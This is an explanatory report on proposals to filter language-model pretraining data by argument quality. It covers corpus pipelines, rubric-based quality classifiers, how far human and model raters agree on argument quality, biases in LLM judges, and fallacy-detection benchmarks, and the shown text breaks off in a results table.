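# Filtering AI training text by argument quality, and the biases such filters would introduce

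## What it would mean to filter training text by argument quality

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the open web, and developers discard most of what they collect before training begins. They do this partly with quality filters, which are automatic rules or small models that select which documents enter the corpus. Today's filters favour qualities such as clean prose or educational content. A filter for argument quality would instead score each document on how good its arguments are and remove the documents that score poorly.

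The proposal needs almost no new tools except a score that tracks argument quality, and it is far from clear that anyone has one.

### From web crawl to training text

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the raw material, at about 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more arriving each month. Software first extracts the readable text from each page and leaves the menus, adverts and page code behind. After that the work is mostly removal. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, gave the counts for its own open model in *Olmo 3* (2025):

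| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based cleaning | Spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only in, say, a header or footer | 9.8 billion |
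| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate that recurs from page to page | 9.7 billion |

Other teams run the steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan. The team first removed exact copies, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then cleaned the remaining text with rules.

The rules remove some kinds of text more than others, though they look neutral because they mostly count characters and words. One common rule drops any page on which letters make up less than 80% of the characters, which removes mathematics as well as garbled pages. Li and colleagues lowered the limit to 26%, loosened or removed several other rules, and kept 34.2 billion documents, where the traditional settings would have kept 12.7 billion.

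The last components of a filter are a score and a threshold. Albalak and colleagues describe a utility function *v* that assigns each document *x* a number, and a selection mechanism that turns the number into a decision. In the simplest case, the developer chooses a threshold *τ* and keeps *x* if *v*(*x*) > *τ*. Instead of applying a cutoff, a developer can also use the score to set how often a document appears in training.

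*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that for DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, rule-based cleaning left 13% of the original text, and deduplication and a quality classifier together reduced that to 2.1%. Filtering at that rate removes much more than bad text, so even a slight preference in the score strongly affects what the model learns from.

### Where the score comes from

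One way to score text without having to define quality is to use examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the standard form of classifier-based quality filtering, in which a developer picks a small set of documents known to be good, trains a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web text, and keeps the top-scoring fraction of the web.

The other way starts from a written definition. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant approach since 2024, when FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, made it popular. For *CuraWeb*, researchers wrote a rubric of nine qualities, most of them on a scale from 0 to 3, with a description of what earns each mark. They gave the rubric and 500,000 sample documents to a labelling model, OpenAI's large model GPT-4o, which wrote out its reasons and then a mark for each quality. They then trained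 a much smaller model, of 300 million parameters, to reproduce GPT-4o's marks, ran it over billions of documents, and filtered those documents by setting thresholds on the scores.

The small classifier is used to save computation. Idahl and colleagues needed 3,936 graphics processors for about three and a half hours to annotate 500 million documents, even with a model of four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The deduplicated pool behind *Olmo 3* is nearly twenty times that size. However, the small classifier learns to predict the labelling model's marks, including its mistakes, from whatever features of the text predict them, without ever using the rubric.

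An argument-quality filter would slot in at the very first step. A developer would rewrite the rubric and leave everything downstream alone. In fact several rubrics already contain a piece of it:

- In *CuraWeb*, a document scores 0 for "logicality" if it contains contradictions, fallacies or unsupported claims, and a 3 for "reasoning" requires freedom from fallacies. The reasoning mark is one of four that the team added together to make a cut and then to weight the sampling. The logicality mark is not among the scores they list for either purpose.
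- *SampleMix* (2025) gives up to two points out of ten for "logicality and analytical depth", and uses the total to weight documents.
- Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, had several large models grade documents on a rubric that includes causal reasoning and factual accuracy, averaged the grades, and trained a small model to copy the average.

So logic already has a small vote in some filters. The proposal would give it the deciding one.

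### What makes an argument good

Researchers usually divide argument quality into three dimensions, which Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, set out with their parts. Take a short argument of the kind people make every day: *My sister gave up coffee in March and hasn't had a headache since, so you should give it up too.*

**Cogency** is logical quality, meaning that the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient for it. The argument here has low cogency. Its premise is believable enough and relevant, but far from sufficient, because headaches come and go and this is only one person.

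**Effectiveness** is rhetorical quality, the power to persuade an audience. It covers the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate tone and good arrangement. The score depends on the audience. The argument may well persuade a friend with a headache to put down the cup, but it will not persuade a neurologist.

**Reasonableness**, or dialectical quality, is how far an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. It covers whether the audience would accept the argument, whether it moves the discussion forward, and whether it deals with counter-arguments. The coffee argument does suggest something the friend could try for a month. But if she has already said that her headaches began after she stopped drinking coffee, the argument doesn't address that objection.

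The argument is also a fallacy, a hasty generalisation. A fallacy resembles a good argument of its kind but fails a check that arguments of that kind must pass. Generalising from cases is a respectable kind of argument (theorists call such recurring patterns argumentation schemes), and its check is whether the cases are numerous and typical enough. One sister's case fails this check, though a large trial of headache patients might pass. Fallacies are hard to detect automatically because a bad argument can share almost all of its wording with a good one.

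The quality of an argument also depends on its context. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on arguments rewritten by language models, deliberately does not define a universal measure of argument quality. It gives the example of an argument that would be good from a five-year-old but bad from a professor at a conference. A web page often does not show who wrote the argument.

### Four things a filter might reward

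"Good reasoning" can refer to several properties that come apart easily, and existing tools measure different ones.

A filter might reward *true conclusions*. If the friend's headaches do come from coffee, a filter for accuracy would not penalize the advice, however poor the reason given for it. The factual part of the *CORTEX* rubric is meant to assess the accuracy of claims.

A filter might instead reward *valid inference*, where the conclusion follows from the premises whether or not they are true. "All mammals lay eggs; whales are mammals; so whales lay eggs" is valid. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises "sound", which is closer to what most people would want a model to learn. Very few everyday arguments are valid in this strict sense, so cogency, which is looser and requires only that the premises give the conclusion sufficient support, is a more usable standard for web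 text.

*Persuasive text* is a different category again. *CLEAR* points out that an argument with wrong premises can still convince people, as fake news does. A filter that selected for persuasiveness could therefore keep effective propaganda and drop a dull but correct technical note.

Finally, a filter might reward text that merely *contains a lot of reasoning*. This is the easiest of the four to score. The "reasoning depth" scale in *Programming with Data* (2026) counts the inferential steps that depend on one another, and text with four or more scores a 4. *propella-1* has a similar scale for logical reasoning depth. A long post arguing that the moon landings were staged can have dozens of dependent steps, so it could score highly despite its false conclusion.

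### The case for the proposal

The case for filtering by argument quality is that models imitate their training text. The web is full of hasty generalisations and conclusions that do not follow, so a model trained on it will reproduce them, while a model trained on well-reasoned text should learn to reason soundly. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024) comes closest to a full statement of this case, though it deals with deception and power-seeking. It proposes having a language model grade pretraining text against chosen principles, then delete the worst and rewrite the doubtful. Clarke would act this early because later tuning may leave an unwanted behaviour in place, where the right prompt can bring it out again. Clarke estimates that the grading would cost about 4.3% of the training bill for a model like GPT-3. Clarke trained no model to test the idea, and concedes that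 a model that never met deceptive text might be worse at spotting it. A model that never met fallacies might likewise be worse at spotting them.

Other work supports parts of the case for such filtering. *Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models* (2025) attributes errors such as affirming the consequent (if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained) to statistical regularities in training data. Xie, in *What is data quality?*, notes that practitioners value text that shows the reasoning behind a conclusion, such as textbooks. But Xie mainly argues that scoring documents one at a time cannot capture quality, which depends on the whole process that generates a dataset and on the model's intended use. For example, a filter could maximize the average score by selecting a million copies of the best-scoring document on the web.

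A model trained on well-reasoned text is also less certain to reason well than one might expect. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), researchers trained a model on 4,600 worked solutions that all ended in the wrong answer. It averaged 63.1% across benchmarks, only 3.2% below the same model trained on correct solutions. Deleting, inserting or shuffling the steps lowered performance far more. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on wrong-answer solutions written by stronger models could even work better than training on correct ones annotated by humans.

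Both experiments suggest that a model can learn a good deal from the form of reasoning, and that a filter which removed every invalid argument might help less than its supporters expect. They don't show that bad arguments are harmless, because both adjusted models that had already been pretrained, and solutions with a wrong final answer often contain many correct steps.

### Two worries

The tools may not measure soundness. Fallacy detectors may recognise what kind of argument they are given without detecting whether it fails, as the title of *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) suggests. Across the annotated *CuraWeb* documents, the mark for logicality has a correlation of 0.66 with the mark for writing, which covers spelling, grammar and polish. Some of that correlation is surely real, since careful writers tend to argue carefully. But a small classifier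 that had learned only to detect polish would still predict the logicality marks fairly well, and its average error would not reveal the problem.

Quality filters also apply one group's standards. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifier filters may remove good text written in dialect, colloquial language or sociolects, the varieties particular to a class, profession or age group. *propella-1* cites evidence that filtering for educational value favours history and science over business, entertainment and travel. Anyone writing an argument-quality rubric would have to decide more contentious matters, such as how much evidence is enough and whether an appeal to feeling counts as a fault, and the filter would then apply those decisions to billions of pages.

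### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published training run appears to have filtered a pretraining corpus with a dedicated argument-quality or fallacy classifier. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, lists the properties that developers have had language models score: educational value, writing style, expertise, professionalism, readability, reasoning, cleanliness and usefulness for training. The reasoning score comes from Meta-rater, a method that combines several ratings to select text, and the survey does not list a score for argument quality.

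The closest approach is *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, to count the false factual claims, reasoning steps and invalid steps in a sample of web documents. Invalid steps included non sequiturs and hasty generalisations. An AI agent then searched for the selection rule that made the best use of these counts, training a small GPT-2-style model of about 125 million parameters on each candidate selection. The measure of success was bits per byte, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it was not trained on.

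The three counts together gave the best result of any set of features, 0.9502 against 0.9518 for a random selection, a difference of 2.1 standard deviations. But a single measure of how predictable each document is, which takes little compute, reached 0.9504, only about a fifth of a standard deviation worse. The team did not test the invalid-step count on its own, so the gain could as easily come from the factual errors or the amount of reasoning. The final recipes, built for the full corpus, use none of the three counts. The held-out text came from the same web corpus, so the test measures how well a model predicts ordinary web pages, including their bad arguments, and gives very little evidence of whether the model reasons any better.

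*CuraWeb* comes close to filtering by argument quality in a different way. Its three-billion-parameter models beat those trained on the best rival corpus by an average of 1.8 points across ten benchmarks, with larger gains in mathematics and general knowledge. However, reasoning was one of many ingredients, and the team never removed it to measure its effect.

Evidence on the proposal therefore has to be indirect. It comes from tools that rate arguments but have not been used to filter a corpus, and from filters used on real corpora that score other properties of the text.

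## Argument-quality raters: how far people and models agree

A program that scores arguments needs human judgements for training, or at least for checking its scores. Researchers have collected such judgements for more than a decade, and the people they ask disagree a great deal. A filter trained on these judgements can therefore learn only some people's view of a good argument, or an average that may match nobody's view.

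### Collecting human judgements

The simplest way to rate arguments is to show them to people and ask for a mark. Wachsmuth and colleagues published a corpus of such ratings in 2017, which later studies still use as a test. Three annotators marked 320 arguments from online debate portals from 1 to 3 on fifteen qualities, including cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, cite the agreement on effectiveness and emotional appeal, where at least two of the three annotators gave the same mark 94.4% of the time. Three people picking marks at random would do so 78% of the time. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, even the two annotators who agreed most reached only 0.26 to 0.45.

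Raters may use a scale differently, so one person's 2 may be another's 3. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked a yes-or-no question instead. They worked at IBM, which had built a system that debates people on stage, and they wanted arguments fit for a speech. Crowd contributors wrote most of the 30,497 arguments, none longer than 210 characters, on 71 topics such as whether to abolish capital punishment. For each argument, ten crowd workers said whether they would recommend that a friend use it, exactly as written, in a speech on the topic. The workers were asked to set aside their own opinions, since people tend to think better of an argument when they like its conclusion.

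An argument's fitness for a speech is different from its soundness. According to *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which describes a smaller IBM set built around the same question, the question leads raters to value efficient phrasing and tolerate few typos. In the published examples, "We should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education" scored 0.05 out of 1, while "The interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" scored 1 as a reason to ban payday loans. Neither argument offers any evidence, and they differ mainly in the quality of their English. A filter trained on these labels would learn a lot about spelling and grammar, and would give lower scores to people who write in a second language.

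The crowd workers also agreed very little. The usual yardstick here is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Averaged over the workers, kappa was 0.12, close to the 0.10 in the earlier IBM set. This is only slightly above chance agreement. If two workers each answered yes to 70% of the arguments, they would agree on 58% by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.12 would mean they agreed on about 63%.

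Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason the workers disagreed about quality. They also had to say which side of the debate each argument supported, and their kappa on that question was 0.83, so they had evidently read the arguments.

Combining ten weak judgements can still produce a usable score. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten workers into two groups of five, the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.42. By the standard formula for pooling raters, this implies that scores from two similar groups of ten would have a correlation of about 0.59. Differences between scores are also more reliable when they are larger. The team asked workers to choose the better of two arguments, and dropped the pairs on which those workers were split. In the remaining pairs, workers chose the higher-scoring argument 66% of the time when the scores were within 0.25 of each other,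 and 90% of the time when they were 0.5 to 0.75 apart. A filter that removed only the arguments with clearly low scores would therefore be more reliable than one with a cutoff near the middle of the range.

Another method is to show someone two arguments on the same topic and ask which is better, which most people find easier than giving a mark. Gienapp and colleagues used this method in 2020 for Webis-ArgQuality-20, a dataset that Ocampo and colleagues describe. It has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 pairs, with a choice recorded for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so there is no way to measure how well the judges agreed. The main safeguard was that clients had to have approved at least 95% of the worker's past jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

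### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn a pile of choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every argument *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of one argument beating another depends only on their two strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose a report of a large trial of headache patients has strength 3, and the story of the sister who gave up coffee has strength 1. The trial report should then win 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of their comparisons. In practice the strengths are unknown, and a computer finds the values that make the recorded choices most likely.

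The model can also rank arguments that nobody has compared directly. If the trial beats the sister three times out of four, and the sister beats a horoscope two times out of three, then strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both results, and the trial should beat the horoscope 86% of the time. This means people need to make fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair of arguments on the same topic in the Webis set would take about 40,000 choices for each quality, and the dataset contains roughly a third of that.

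Such strengths are hard to use in a filter, which has to apply one threshold to the whole web. Only the ratios between strengths are meaningful, and people compared arguments only within a topic, so a strength of 3 on one topic can't be compared with a strength of 3 on another. The best argument in a poor batch can score as high as the best in an excellent one.

The model also assigns each argument only one strength. If half of all readers always preferred the trial argument to the sister argument, and the other half always preferred the sister argument, the two would get equal strengths, just as if everyone had found them impossible to tell apart.

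### How closely models match people

Ocampo and colleagues used the Webis data to test whether language models could do the crowd workers' job. They gave all 13,952 pairs to twelve open-weight models (which anyone can download) from five families, with 7 to 104 billion parameters. For each pair, they asked the model which argument was stronger logically, rhetorically and dialectically, as three separate questions, and it had to answer each with "A", "B" or "Tie". They tried three prompts: the bare question, the question with three examples already judged by people, and the question with definitions of each quality's parts and an instruction to think step by step. This was hardly a fair test of the last prompt, because the model could output only its final label and couldn't write out the steps. The team ran everything three times, took the majority answer, and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths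 to the results.

The best performer was Llama-70B, a model from Meta, when its prompt included the examples. Its argument strengths had a correlation of 0.473 with the human ones. Correlations based only on the order of the arguments were 0.477 (Spearman) and 0.327 (Kendall). So the model recovered part of the human ranking, but clearly not most of it. On single pairs, it gave the same label as the crowd worker 52.9% of the time, compared with about 47% for a program that always answered "A".

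The paper's headline kappa of 0.493 makes the agreement look much better than this. Random answers should give a kappa of 0, but in this study they scored 0.286, and always answering "A" scored between 0.41 and 0.44. Applying the usual formula to the team's published label counts gives Llama-70B a kappa of no more than about 0.2. The published figure can be a poor measure of agreement. Olmo 2 7B, one of the smallest models, scored 0.40 even though, with examples in its prompt, it answered "B" on 86% to 94% of pairs and its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the human one.

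Other models also tended to favour one position in the pair. Llama-70B picked "A" as the more logical argument in 65% of pairs, compared with 45% for people, and Command-R-104B did so in up to 84%. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders, but Ocampo and colleagues do not report doing this.

The better models rarely changed their answers when the question was repeated. The team reports that labels differed across runs in at most 7.75% of cases, but that figure counts only the pairs that got three different labels in three runs. It comes from the least stable set-up, Mistral-22B with examples, which gave the same label every time for only 35% of pairs. Llama-70B with examples never changed a label, which is surprising at the randomness setting the team chose and may mean that the runs were not fully independent. Stability is a weak reason to choose a model, since the smallest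 models were among the most stable and agreed least with people.

The most important result for a filter may be that Llama-70B agreed with people about equally often on all three qualities (53.0% of pairs for logic, 52.8% for rhetoric and 53.0% for dialectic). Ocampo and colleagues take this to mean that no quality was harder to judge than another. But the results would look the same if the model formed one general impression of each argument and reported it whatever the question. The three questions differ by only one word in the basic prompt, and the team concedes that a model might rate logic by how confident the phrasing is. Like the logicality marks in *CuraWeb*, a cogency filter built on such a rater would risk rewarding polish.

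Combining several models, as *CORTEX* did for its quality scores, would not necessarily help either, because averaging removes the quirks of single models but not the biases they share. Without examples, Qwen2.5-72B produced a ranking that correlated at 0.83 with Llama-70B's but only 0.46 with the human ranking.

### How good could a model be?

These results are hard to interpret because only one crowd worker judged each pair. Llama-70B is nearly as good as a person if a second worker would have agreed with the first on 55% of pairs, but far behind if the figure is 80%. The IBM results suggest that agreement between workers would be low, but they come from a different task.

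The twelve models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, since the newest of them came out in early 2025. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the test with current models. A stronger model would probably close whatever part of the gap comes from poor reading, but it could not close the part that comes from one crowd worker's passing whim, which can't be predicted from the text.

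Earlier studies found mixed results. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, compared GPT-3 and PaLM 2 with expert and novice raters on the 2017 corpus and found moderately high agreement with the experts on most qualities. Adding a model as an extra annotator also raised agreement within the group. This increase is weak evidence that the model judges arguments well, because any rater who stays close to the average will raise agreement, including one who shares the group's blind spots. Ocampo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 ranked arguments less well than models trained for the task.

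*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable result. It used debates that people had voted on and found that language models were as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and that several models combined did better than people. However, votes measure persuasiveness, and a persuasive argument can be unsound.

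Agreement with people may also be the wrong test. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language-model systems label 2,560 messages from schoolteachers and other educators, using a list of 72 codes. They measured the overlap between two labellers as the number of codes both had used divided by the number either had used. Two people overlapped by 0.52 on average, and a person and a model by only 0.30, which most researchers would take as a sign that the models had done worse. An independent expert then compared 855 pairs of labellings without knowing who had made them, and preferred the human's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, the expert rejected what the people had agreed on and sided with the models.

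The result is evidence against treating Llama-70B's 52.9% as a simple measure of error, because some of the disagreements may be the crowd worker's mistakes. But labelling messages is a different task from judging arguments, and a single expert's taste is hardly a neutral standard either.

### Noise or different standards?

Low agreement between people could be noise from haste, slips or unclear instructions, in which case the remedy is to average ratings from more people. But if people hold different standards, the average gives the minority's view little weight and may not match any actual reader's view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives a small example in which four men and four women rated the offensiveness of the same online comment. Both groups had the same average, but the men's ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, while two of the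 women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

With each rater's individual answers, one can in principle tell whether raters disagree because of random error or because they hold different standards. A rater whose standard counts against personal stories will mark them down repeatedly, while random error would make the scores vary without a pattern. Researchers have seldom published individual answers. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 argument-quality datasets and found individual answers in only 24, of which they considered 14 relevant for studying differences of perspective.

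For 45 of the 103 datasets, there was no information about who the raters were. Where researchers had used in-house annotators and reported their education, the annotators always had higher education, often with a background in language technology. Only five datasets had annotators chosen for balance, for example of gender or political ideology. English appears in 89 datasets. The existing data therefore mostly reflect the standards of people who are either unknown or from a narrow group.

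Some common practices settle the question in favour of noise before anyone has looked. In three of the datasets, researchers excluded annotators whose labels were inconsistent with their fellows'. The IBM team kept such people but counted them less. It gave each worker a reliability score, namely the worker's average kappa with the others, and computed an argument's quality as

score = (summed reliability of workers who said yes) / (summed reliability of all its workers)

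Suppose two workers with a reliability of 0.2 say yes to an argument and one with a reliability of 0.05 says no. The plain average is 0.67, and the weighted score is 0.89. The weighted score is better if the third worker was clicking at random. But perhaps the third worker was the only one who wanted evidence before accepting a claim, in which case the weighting nearly removes the rater a cogency filter needs most. Gretz and colleagues checked the method on pairs of arguments that the weighted and plain scores ranked differently. Workers choosing directly between the two arguments agreed with the weighted score 59% of the time. But those workers came from the same selected group, so the check could not reveal a standard that the group lacked.

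Romberg and colleagues argue for what they call a perspectivist approach, which keeps every annotator's answers and trains models to represent the differences. Few researchers have tried this so far. Romberg (2022) trained a model to predict how subjective a label was, to identify when the majority should not be trusted, and Heinisch and colleagues (2023) compared ways of modelling individual annotators. A filter based on this approach might remove only the documents that every kind of reader rates badly. This would protect minority standards but let through much more text.

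The perspectivist case is strongest for effectiveness, which depends on the audience. It is weaker for cogency, since a reader who finds the sister's story sufficient has made a mistake. Romberg and colleagues still expect people with different experiences and values to disagree about logical quality too, which is plausible for questions like how much evidence is enough. They accept that some disagreement is error, but there are too few individual answers on record to tell yet how much.

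Using a model to label text does not solve the problem, because the model applies its own standard. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open-weight models with raters of known gender, age, race and education on how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. When not told whose view to take, the models agreed most with White and college-educated raters, and equally with men and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' similarity to White raters and to Black raters was 0.089 for models that had only been pretrained and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group tended to move its ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. Nobody has shown the same for ratings of arguments, but developers should not rely on a prompt to make a model's ratings represent everyone.

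### What sways a model besides the argument

A rater should give the same score to the same reasoning however it is presented. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested whether language models do. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and changed only the presentation, for instance by adding a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that 87% had found it unhelpful. Seven models scored every version from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more easily swayed models, which gave unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

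| What the change concerned | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity with reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Cited authority | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claims about careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Named source, such as GPT-4 or GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

In all seven models, unfavourable cues lowered scores far more than favourable ones raised them. Praise from reviewers, though favourable, also lowered scores. The average penalty ranged from 0.35 standard deviations for GPT-4.1 to 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, while the gain from favourable cues never exceeded 0.16. A penalty of half a standard deviation would move a document from the median to about the 31st percentile, low enough to exclude it from a heavily filtered corpus.

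Some of these shifts are reasonable. If 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, that is some evidence about its quality. But many web pages contain bylines, comments and reference lists, and a filter that responded to them would partly be scoring reputation.

Xu and colleagues also offer a possible remedy. In three open-weight models, each kind of cue shifted the model's internal activity in a characteristic direction, and subtracting that shift brought scores back close to normal. Given one spoiled and one sound judgement from benchmarks it had not seen, a simple detector based on the shift would rank them correctly 82% of the time, against 63% for a language model that saw only the text. A developer could use such a detector to discard suspect scores before training the small classifier on the rest.

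Earlier work found that models favour long answers, but newer models may do so less. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 50 questions. Padding an answer usually lowered its score slightly, from 9.12 to 8.78 in the case of GPT-4o. An incorrect or irrelevant citation cut GPT-4o's score to 3.94, and a factual error cut GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38. A good rater should penalise such flaws heavily, but these large drops are hard to reconcile with how the team built the test. It had kept only altered answers that GPT-4o scored at about 9 or more, so GPT-4o apparently gave the same text very different marks at two stages of the study.

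Both of these studies used answers to questions, but Chen and Eger tested the effect of emotional tone in actual arguments. They collected 250 pairs of English and German arguments. Each pair took the same side on the same topic, and one argument was emotional while the other was not. GPT-4o made the emotional argument less emotional and the other more emotional, while keeping the content. People then judged which argument in each pair was more convincing. In 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments, the rewriting did not change the verdict. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In a set of German arguments on topics such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. A rubric with one fixed rule about emotion would be wrong for one of these kinds of text.

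Eleven language models reacted to emotion about as often as people did, but not on the same arguments. Their scores for predicting individual human verdicts and reactions ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, where guessing would give about 0.33. When the prompt included a sample explanation that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 and the smallest model tested shifted to treating emotion as a fault more often than as a strength. A rubric that includes "free of fallacies" might have the same side effect.

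The evidence on the arguer's gender is more limited. Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025), in *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 rate 2,184 arguments by company representatives in earnings calls at Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook. Repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other better than two human annotators did, but the models matched the human labels only 44% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the quality being rated.

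The researchers then told the models that the speaker was a man or a woman and added a prejudiced sentence to the prompt. Scores changed by an average of 0.03 to 0.22 points on scales of 0 to 2 (0 to 1 for objectivity). Gemma 2 showed the clearest difference between the sexes. Its persuasiveness scores changed by 0.19 points for men, mostly upwards, and by 0.09 for women. GPT-4o's scores changed by similar amounts for both. Because the prompts that gave the speaker's gender always included a prejudiced sentence, the experiment cannot show how much a name or pronoun on an ordinary web page would matter.

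## Fallacy detectors: recognising a pattern of argument or judging it

People disagree so much about how good an argument is that a developer might prefer to ask a narrower question. A fallacy detector is a program that decides whether an argument commits one of a list of known errors, such as the slippery slope. This seems more objective than a score for overall quality because each error has a definition. The best detectors do well on some standard tests, but those tests contain almost no sound arguments that resemble fallacies, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector can tell the two apart.

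### Schemes and critical questions

Two comments under a news story might both claim that the Arctic is warming faster than the rest of the planet, one citing a climatologist and the other a talk-show host. Both arguments have the same form: this person says so and should know, so it is probably true. This form is an argumentation scheme. The philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue lists more than sixty such schemes, though other theorists dispute how he distinguishes them.

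An argument has to survive certain checks that go with its scheme, which Walton called critical questions. For expert opinion, they include whether the person cited is a genuine expert and whether the claim falls within that person's field. The climatologist passes. The talk-show host fails, so the comment that cites him commits the fallacy called appeal to authority, even though its conclusion is true. Other fallacies resemble respectable schemes in the same way:

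| Fallacy | Respectable scheme | Critical question |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Expert opinion | Is this person a real expert on the subject? |
| Hasty generalisation | Generalising from a sample | Is the sample large and typical enough? |
| Slippery slope | Argument from consequences | Is each step likely to lead to the next? |
| Appeal to tradition | Argument from precedent or established practice | Do the reasons for the practice still hold? |
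| False dilemma | Choosing by elimination | Are these really the only options? |

Researchers use fallacy detectors to decide whether an argument is fallacious (detection) and to name the fallacy (classification). A filter needs only detection, but classification is much easier to do by matching patterns in the wording. A program that had only learned to match phrases like "according to" could correctly name every appeal to authority in a set of fallacies, without any information about who was being cited. Used as a filter, it would delete arguments that cite a climatologist on climate along with those that cite a talk-show host.

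### The standard tests

Five public collections turn up again and again in this research, and their makers found their fallacies in very different ways.

Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Fallacy Detection*, introduced LOGIC, a set of 2,449 short examples, mostly from quiz websites. Its categories are rather loose; according to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), "intentional fallacy" also contains cases of moving the goalposts and shifting the burden of proof. A bigger problem for filtering is that LOGIC contains no sound arguments, so it can't be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags one. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) works around this by taking valid sentences from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions. However, a program can then separate fallacious from valid examples by telling quiz questions from photo captions,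 without judging any reasoning.

*Argotario* (Habernal, Hannemann and colleagues, 2017) turned collecting fallacies into an online game. In *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions*, Sahai, Balalau and Horincar (2021) looked for Reddit comments that mention a fallacy, used those mentions as rough labels, and cleaned up the results.

Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, paid 143 crowd workers to write comments on 648 news articles. Each worker had instructions either to commit a particular fallacy or to argue without one, and GPT-4 suggested improvements to the drafts. This produced the largest of the five sets, but the labels record what the workers were instructed to write. Two experts read 237 of the comments and found 12 that looked like fallacies but were valid.

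Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) built MAFALDA by merging several earlier collections, including LOGIC and the Reddit set. They discarded the old labels and relabelled 200 of the texts themselves, allowing more than one answer where several were defensible. The work took 130 person-hours, or 39 minutes per text, which gives some idea of how hard it is to label fallacies carefully.

Detectors are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are fallacies (precision) with the share of fallacies that the detector flags (recall). A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best scores reported by Yeh and colleagues for CoCoLoFa and the Reddit set, and by Helwe and colleagues for MAFALDA. The scores for LOGIC and Argotario come from *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025). Jeong and colleagues also gave their models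 questions about each argument that another model had generated.

| Test set | Texts | Texts without a fallacy | F1 for detection | F1 for classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 2,449 | 0 | – | 0.79 |
| Argotario | 1,338 | 429 | – | 0.83 |
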